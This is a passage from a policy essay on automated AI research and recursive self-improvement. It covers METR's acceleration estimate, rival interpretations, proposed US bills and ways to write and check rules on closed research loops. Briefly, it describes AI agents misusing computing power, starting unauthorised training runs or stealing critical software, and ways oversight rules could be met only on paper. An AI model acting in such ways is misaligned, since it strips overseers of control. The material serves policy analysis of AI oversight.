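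Companies can also amplify one another's progress. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 units of further improvement at that company and, through published research or shared tools, 0.3 units at the other. Neither company would sustain acceleration alone, but together they produce 1.1 units of further improvement for each initial unit. Someone who examined each company separately would miss this.

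### What could hold progress back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips, the gain depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. Extra labour can make up for scarce computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcity eventually sets a limit if it is below 1. If the two inputs carry equal weight at the start, a hundredfold increase in labour raises total research effort about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase almost doubles research effort, and no amount of additional labour would fully double it.

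Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for acceleration. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted only experiments of that size, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software alone could then cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

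The data cannot settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. In practice, the outcome depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and AI systems might learn to do it better. But the transformer brings large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power, and small experiments could easily undervalue a method like that.

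Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly made up for this in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which works well there because feedback is quick. AI research also offers quick feedback, whereas biology often requires slow physical experiments. A closed loop might therefore become much better at AI research while improving only slowly in other fields.

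Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, if people must do 10% of the work at their old speed, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this human-only share as shrinking as AI improves. If it shrinks by 1% for every 1% improvement in AI, each doubling of AI's quality halves the share and doubles the maximum speed-up. If AI became cheaper to run but no better at the remaining tasks, the share would stay at 10% and the maximum speed-up at tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that running more agents becomes less and less valuable if the human labour they depend on does not grow too. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will take longest to automate. The judgement that agents lacked in the experiments by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues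 is an obvious candidate.

Training runs take time no matter how many researchers a company has. The longest now last three months or more. If research moved at ten times today's pace, the rest of the field would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress during one such run, and the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. Companies could respond with shorter runs or by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows how much these methods can improve models. If the gains are small, the loop would produce fewer generations of models. Checkers would have more time for each model, but it would differ much more from the previous one.

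Researchers also cannot always solve the parts of a problem at the same time, because some questions depend on the answers to others. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Economists have tested their models mostly on fields that grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has seen what happens when a research workforce grows from thousands to millions.

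### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether progress has already accelerated comes from METR, which had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

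METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress was then about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They had not expected such a large speedup so soon, and they now think AI systems will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027.

The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted, to avoid helping its competitors, had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it could disagree about the cause.

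The estimated acceleration also depends on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable methods give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and agents do best on that kind of work.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but Anthropic's policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk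 from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it.

The doubling might even understate AI's effect on research itself. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data, so research work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress. In the standard model, the required increase in research labour depends on λ. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour if λ is 0.5, but only about 1.6 times if λ is 1.40, the value used in the 17-month calculation. A good measure of how much AI has added to research labour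 would therefore also help to test the tenfold forecast.

### Why Epoch AI's index shows no new speed-up

Epoch AI tracks the best score any model has reached on its own index. It finds that this score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models that don't reason in this way improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's data therefore show one clear acceleration, in 2024, but no second one like the one METR found.

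Both findings can be correct, because Epoch AI tracks the industry's leading model while METR's main estimate tracks one company. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, and a company behind it speeds up from 7 points a year to 14. The second company has doubled its pace, but the industry's frontier rises no faster than before.

METR also included models that Anthropic had not released, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models are hard to fit into that account.

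The indexes probably also contain different tasks. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. Coding matters more for a research loop, so Anthropic's index may show the start of one sooner, but it could also exaggerate how quickly AI is improving in general.

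Epoch AI has found signs that AI is speeding up engineers' work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a study of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors completed more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. These figures depend on the models' estimates, and faster engineering does not guarantee faster research.

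### The case against a lasting acceleration

The sceptics' most direct challenge concerns the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also roughly doubled their pace once, in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because the agents of the time were not good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. On this view, each company has had one speed-up from a new training method, and neither is evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

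This explanation fits the public data well, and it fits METR's belief that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also explains why the industry's frontier has not accelerated twice. Outsiders have no good way to choose between the two explanations, because METR's attribution to AI rests partly on evidence they cannot see. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the scores quite well. In both accounts, Anthropic is still moving faster than before.

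Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to performance in real research. He compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, based on benchmarks, with figures that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. The benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the gap is growing. If so, the progress behind rising scores may add much less to research labour than models of an intelligence explosion assume.

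The scale of an index can also mislead. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale. The same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Gaining twice as many points a year therefore means twice the progress only if a point at the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

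Even a real doubling caused by AI would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Companies could get one large gain from coding agents and then have to wait for experiments, chips or human judgement. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly linear before and after the change, which looks more like a single step than the steadily rising pace that r above 1 would produce. But about one year of data is very little for telling the two apart.

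Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, accepts part of this in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks there is strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. Anthropic's doubling counts against the view that scarce computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but leaves open the more plausible view that the shortage will begin to matter later. He also argues that people who deny AI's role still have to explain why progress became faster. If research labour grew less than METR believes, each unit of research must have produced more than expected, which would strengthen the feedback.

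A new training method could explain the acceleration without implying that such gains will continue. Anthropic's next few models should help show which explanation is right. If the gains from reasoning simply arrived late, the company's progress should continue along its new straight line or flatten as the method matures. If AI is driving the acceleration, the line should bend upwards again without a comparable new method or a surge in computing power to explain it.

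## The case for and against regulating closed loops

Some legislators want to act before Anthropic's next models arrive. On 6 November 2026, a day after METR published its assessment of the company, the Texas congressman Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He later called a short bill on the subject a priority for the new Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

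The argument for a law limiting closed loops starts from the claim that the loop itself is where people would lose practical control of AI research. The loop would begin inside companies before any release, so rules that cover only products on sale would come too late. Governments could limit the loop while people kept using AI for everything else. Competition stops any one company from limiting it alone, so the limit has to come from outside the companies.

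A law's regulatory target, the thing it measures or forbids, usually differs from the harm legislators want to prevent. A speed limit targets speed to prevent crashes, and it works because speed is easy to measure and closely related to crashes. A law on closed loops would work the same way only if closure were closely related to the loss of practical control.

### Whether the loop is the right target

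Many people who have studied automated AI research are worried about control. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen worried that it would amplify every other danger from AI, and 17 worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

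These figures do not show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as the intelligence explosion, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Claude to sort the interviews by position on the main questions, and did not measure how often different coders would have sorted them the same way.

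The two most common worries are about speed and understanding, and neither depends on whether the loop is fully closed. A laboratory with one person in the loop might move almost as fast as one with none, and if that person approves changes without reading them, nobody understands the research. Karpathy's autoresearch program, meanwhile, is closed and harmless. Closure is therefore only a rough guide to the loss of practical control. It matters more when people do nothing, as they often do when they are confused or disagree, because an open loop then stops while a closed one continues.

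The claim that the loop would begin inside companies is easier to support. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves. A fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. (The paper's abstract says that 17 of the 25 expected more internal use, without explaining the difference.) The usual reason given for keeping the models internal was that a company would not want to give its competitors such a useful tool. The shortage of computing power also came up in ten interviews. One former employee of a leading company thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

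Other researchers expected companies to release their models because they need the revenue. So far companies have usually used a model internally first and sold it later, which is enough for the argument. IFP adds that the California and New York laws on frontier AI cover internal models, but that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose its July incident.

Showing that governments could limit the loop without restricting ordinary use is harder. The model that repairs a shop's website can also repair the code that trains its successor, so a law against models capable of AI research would take away the shop's tool as well. A law against an activity, such as letting AI systems change a frontier model without human approval, would let the shop keep its tool, though later versions would probably improve more slowly.

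### Why companies might not limit it alone

Several heads of AI companies have offered to slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists two such offers from early 2026. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. These offers require no action unless others slow down, but they may still be sincere.

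Whether an agreement would hold depends on what a company would gain by breaking it. Suppose a company has only one rival and assigns a value of 4 to both of them limiting the loop, 2 to neither limiting it, and 1 to being the only one that does. If being the only one without a limit is worth 5, the company will not limit the loop whatever its rival does, and only a penalty would change that. If it is worth 3, the company will prefer to limit the loop as long as it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so it mainly needs a reliable way to check whether the rival is doing so.

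More rivals make this harder. If the company has four rivals and any one could spoil the agreement, it needs more than a 50% chance that all four will hold back. If they decide independently, each must be more than 84% likely to do so, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. A law with inspections could make each company more confident that the others will hold back, even if all of them already wanted to.

It is unclear which case applies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, says Anthropic has told investors that recursive self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) also quotes Amodei's September warning that such research "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The institute treats this as hypocrisy,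 but a company that sincerely wanted a limit would behave the same way if it did not trust its rivals to observe one. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Either way, this supports a common rule for the companies, but not necessarily one made by a single government. An American law would deal with competition among American companies but leave their foreign rivals free to continue.

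### From a red line to draft laws

Scientists at the 2024 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing demanded "explicit human approval and assistance" for any AI system that improved itself. Approval and assistance are different requirements. Approval is a form of formal control, and a manager could give it once for a whole year of research. Assistance means that people take part in the work, which would rule out a closed loop if their part was necessary. Some later quotations, including one in the paper by Field and colleagues, leave out "and assistance", which makes the red line much weaker.

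In September 2025, campaigners at the United Nations General Assembly launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The call opens with a much wider set of dangers than those of closed loops, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and warns that meaningful human control will become harder to exert.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

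The statement's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, signed the statement the same month he described Anthropic as pushing toward a fully closed loop. IFP points out that the statement gives no specific justification for its claims. IFP finds some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but considers the evidence of serious risk, and of the value of pacing, mostly qualitative.

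Twenty-two political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, signed a more specific call on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not mention self-improvement, and if "deployment" means public release, the tests would come after a model had started work on its successor.

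Three days later, three civil society groups tried to fill this gap. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomes the leaders' call and asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The groups write that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and that governments should use these limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts can verify. They also want an authority that can make developers show that the models they use internally are safe.

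The Future of Life Institute was one of the signatories, and on 28 September its policy director went further. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel credited the proposal to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. By 18 November the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, was calling on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to support laws that would make its competitors stop too.

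### What the American bills would cover

American legislators have proposed everything from monitoring automated AI research to imprisoning people who build systems capable of it.

| Proposal | What it covers | What would happen | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can automate or materially speed up advanced AI research | Developers would have to report | Introduced in June 2026 |
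| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI systems that research and develop later models on their own | A federal centre would track the trend, test for the ability and request company figures | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait | A ban, with criminal penalties | Introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 |
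| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls | A ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Announced in September 2026 |
| Casar's narrower bill | Recursive self-improvement | A ban until people have the situation under better control | Proposed in November 2026 |

Congress has not passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders. If any of these bills does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

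Reason found that the Sanders and Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The bill instead lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits also include a system's ability to deceive people and its ability to modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone, inside or outside a company, from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits.

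The bill would therefore ban an ability, whether or not anyone used it in a closed loop. Its sponsors said when they announced it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes from this that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It may spare simpler ones, but that does little for the shop owner, whose coding tool runs on a model with at least one of the listed traits.

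The bill's loose wording matters more because the penalties are severe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer could therefore face prison for recklessly building something whose legal definition depends on what it "could lead to".

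Congressman Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is closer to a ban on the loop itself. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or shutdown controls would face criminal penalties.

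Khanna's summary refers to models that improve themselves, and a court might read this too literally. Today's models mostly help build other models and do not rewrite their own parameters. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna, Sol did not change. A company could argue that no model in a long series of such models had improved itself. A law would have to cover the research process that links one model to the next, as the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act does by referring to "subsequent AI models".

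That bill would not ban anything. Its sponsors, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, present it as a response to the July statement. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, explains that federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate how much AI development work they complete without human review. This estimate would come closer to measuring loop closure than the share of code that AI writes does. But evaluators could request it only from companies that had agreed to work with them.

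### Vague lines and precise ones

A vague law could cover far too much, because even researchers talk loosely about self-improvement. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned compiler optimisation, in which a program automatically makes other programs run faster. Programmers have relied on it for decades, and it also speeds up AI research.

A law could avoid this by covering only loops that are closed, recursive and open-ended. That would exclude AlphaEvolve, where people choose the problems, and autoresearch, where the tiny model never does any research. But a forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A company could keep its loop technically open without giving people much practical control, either by hiring someone to approve every change or by having AI systems write three research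 plans and asking a manager to pick one.

Legislators could use a broader standard, as negligence law does when it requires reasonable care without listing every careless act. A company would have to keep meaningful human control of its research, and a regulator or court would decide whether it had. This would make evasion harder, but companies would also find it harder to know in advance what was legal, and officials would have more power to decide cases as they liked.

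A fixed line is also hard to time. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that AI research might cross a line without much happening, and that the line would then look "pretty silly". A possible example comes from another researcher they interviewed, who suggested in 2025 that an AI system training a 7-billion-parameter model almost alone would be a meaningful sign of progress. In 2026 A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training of a model more than four times that size without human involvement. It only partly met the milestone because it did not do the pretraining, but a law based on that milestone might already have stopped a fairly harmless project.

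Drawing the line later might leave too little time to act. If legislators waited until agents could invent training methods as well as people can, the remaining steps to a closed loop might take only months. Progress may also be too gradual for there to be an obvious place to draw a line, as one interviewee argued.

Field and colleagues report that the 25 researchers were split on red lines, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. One former employee of a leading company defended the basic idea of a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule will sometimes stop the wrong project, but a company under pressure can't easily get an exception to it.

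Requiring transparency is less burdensome than imposing a limit if the danger turns out to be small, and it would help governments decide where a limit should go. By itself, though, it would let a regulator see a problem without giving it the power to correct it. The monitoring bill would therefore be useful preparation for a limit, but it could not replace one.

### What a limit would cost

AI that improved faster might also produce cures for diseases, new technologies and economic growth sooner. IFP says this is why any decision to slow down should not be taken lightly. Delay harms people who die waiting for a treatment, even if nobody can identify them in advance.

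Whether a limit is worth the benefits it gives up depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a one-year limit gives up 1 unit of benefits, and a permanent loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm. The limit is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the harm at only 20 units would need a reduction of more than 5 points. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the calculation is mostly useful for showing why reasonable people disagree.

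It also applies each year. A second year of delay must lower the risk by another 0.1 points, which it will not do unless someone has used the time to make the research safer. Brakel, AI Safety Connect and Khanna all want a limit that would end once automated research was safe enough, but they have not said what evidence would show that it was. Without such a standard, a temporary limit could easily become permanent, or end as soon as the companies found a sympathetic government.

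Research could speed up even under a limit. If a closed loop could run at ten times today's pace and a law held it to three, people would still get new technology much sooner than they do now. IFP suggests moving researchers and chips away from only the most dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies could reassign them to bringing existing AI to more people, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against misuse. This plan relies on people and chips being easy to move, but researchers who are good at training large models may be less useful at defending hospitals against cyberattacks.

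### Rivals abroad

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar says that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their concern is reasonable, because a law that binds only the more cautious country could let the less cautious one get ahead.

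A lead gives a country time to limit its own companies only while its rivals are still unable to close the loop. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and a law holds the American companies to today's pace. If a closed loop let the Chinese companies advance at twice that pace, they would catch up in nine months. At ten times that pace, they would catch up in one month.

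Chinese companies might not try. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that companies there were "very application oriented" and that most people discussing an intelligence explosion online thought it was far off or impossible. This was one person's impression in 2025, and the evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research could change minds in China as well as in Washington.

A country that won the race would also gain little if it then lost control of its own research. Winning is therefore not always better than losing, though a careless rival that won could cause the same disaster. Both risks are reasons for the countries to reach an agreement. Khanna's bill and the Sanders and Casar bill would each have the American government seek one, along with export controls. IFP thinks a reliable agreement would probably need better ways to check what each side is doing.

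### Who would gain power from the rule

Leading companies could shape a rule to suit themselves. AI Safety Connect wants governments to build their common threshold from limits companies have already set. This would be quick, but it would let the companies influence how strict the threshold is. Khanna would require AI companies to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which the largest companies could afford most easily. He says he based his bill on talks with safety organisations, not on requests from AI executives, but companies could still lobby to change it.

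Having no rule could also concentrate power. In six interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers worried that the first company or country to automate AI research would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Concern about powerful companies is therefore a better reason to write the rule carefully than to have no rule.

Governments could also abuse regulation. An agency that licenses the training of AI models could delay the applications of companies that had offended the president, or demand changes to what their models say about politics. Some of the researchers told Field and colleagues that enforcing a red line would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

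The danger of surveillance depends mainly on how many people the law covers. Auditors inside a few very large companies would not be watching the public. But a program as small as autoresearch is already a closed loop, so a ban on every closed loop would require the government to monitor what ordinary programmers run on their own machines. A ban on closed loops only at frontier developers would avoid most of this monitoring, at least until small developers could do the same research.

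Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed keeping more of this power outside government. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies, which would set standards and certify the developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Specialist bodies could probably revise their standards faster than Congress can revise a law, and a developer that disliked one body could go to another.

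Ball designed this scheme for frontier AI in general, and it fits closed loops less well. A company could decline to take part, so the scheme would not end competition between companies that held back and those that didn't. Protection from customers' lawsuits also gives companies little reason to change what happens inside their laboratories. Brakel would reject the bargain, since he insists that governments must not shield AI companies from liability.

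### A limit that waits for a threshold

IFP proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move their resources elsewhere. IFP does not claim that automation already justifies these incentives, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to prepare guidelines now, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

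This lets people agree on a policy even if they disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Those who expect one get a plan for it, and those who don't can accept the same plan because they believe nobody will ever use it. IFP also argues that a government without a plan might react to a serious incident with a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

IFP judges policies by whether they focus on serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and remain worthwhile if the danger proves small. It also says policies should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create an agency that someone is likely to misuse. The monitoring bill does well by these standards. The Sanders and Casar bill does badly, mainly because it would ban models that people already use. Khanna's bill targets a more specific danger but would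 give a new agency a great deal of power.

The conditional rule still requires a decision about where to draw the line, and incentives may be too weak. A company that expects to gain a decisive lead from a closed loop would need a very large subsidy to give up the loop, so the companies that value the loop most would be the most likely to refuse the incentives.

A threshold also has to leave time to act. IFP asks how long policymakers would have if capabilities kept growing exponentially. Suppose an agency needs six months to investigate a report, consult the company and issue an order. During that time, a company working at ten times today's pace would make what is now five years' worth of progress. Legislators would therefore have to decide the consequences of crossing a threshold before anyone reached it, when they would also know least about where to set it.

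## How a rule on closed loops could be written and checked

A law that fixes consequences in advance must specify something an inspector can observe. A company's AI agents might redesign the training recipe for its next model every night, changing the data mix, the training settings and the code that scores the model's answers. Each morning, a manager reads a two-page summary, looks at the test scores and signs, and training continues with the new recipe. The loop is open because it would stop without her signature, but she may understand very little of what she approves.

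Legislators could write at least five kinds of rule for this laboratory:

| Form of rule | What it measures | Who would check it | How the laboratory could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required approval | Whether a person approved each change | An inspector with access to the approval records | The manager signs without understanding |
| Capability trigger | What the models can do, or how fast they are improving | So far, mostly the company itself | The company decides that its models fall just short |
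| Reported indicators | How much AI does and how closely people oversee it | The company, an auditor or a government office | The company picks convenient definitions or looks less hard for problems |
| Waiting period | The days between finishing a model and using it for research | Anyone with access to the usage logs | The company calls a new model an update |
| Comprehension audit | Whether the responsible people can explain the work | Independent auditors | Staff memorise an explanation |

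### Approval by a person

An approval rule, the easiest kind to write, could forbid any change to a frontier model's training until a named employee has approved it. The overnight laboratory already meets this requirement. A company's software could enforce the rule, and an inspector could check the records in an afternoon.

For the signature to mean more, the rule must specify what the manager has to know before she signs. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, noted that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government, they proposed four safeguards for AI developers:

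- Understand thoroughly how the company trains and tests its systems and how it knows they are safe, even as AI takes over this work.
- Be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.
- Quickly tell the home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes out of AI-accelerated research.
- Protect critical software from theft, whether by people or by the AI systems themselves.

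Companies should have the safeguards on understanding and computing power in place by the time agents automate most of their research and engineering. Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, a company has reached that point if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers.

No company will run that experiment, but a survey gives a rough answer. If agents multiply each person's output by m, giving up the agents leaves 1/m of the output, while laying off half the staff leaves about half. A company has therefore reached the point once m exceeds 2. Anthropic's research staff put m at about 4 in March 2026. The company thought this somewhat too high, but any figure above 2 gives the same answer. By this definition, the two safeguards are probably already due at Anthropic.

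The safeguards on disclosure and theft would apply later, once AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never reach that point. They also call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so legislators could not simply copy them into a law. But most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, according to the paper, so a company that started when it appeared in April 2025 would not be ready before the spring of 2027.

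The safeguard on understanding would change the overnight laboratory the most. The manager would need to know why the agents changed the recipe, and she could not leave the safety evidence to another AI system without a compelling reason to trust it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments interview technical staff to learn about emerging risks, but they do not explain how an outsider would confirm that the staff understand their own systems.

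A regulator might instead set a minimum time for each review. Suppose a night's changes come to 4,000 lines of code and a careful reader manages 400 lines an hour. The review would take ten hours, which is too long for one morning, so the company would have to hire more reviewers, ask the agents for smaller changes or slow down. However, the manager could meet the minimum without reading the code by leaving the file open on her screen for ten hours.

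### Triggers in company policies

A rule could also apply only once AI systems become good enough at AI research to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already contain triggers of this kind. The OpenAI document dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach.

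| Company and level | Threshold | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress | Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, and a delay in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, "High" | Every researcher in effect gains a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Safeguards before deployment |
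| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a risk review before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Models can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | The same review, with a recommendation that the whole industry adopt exceptional security |

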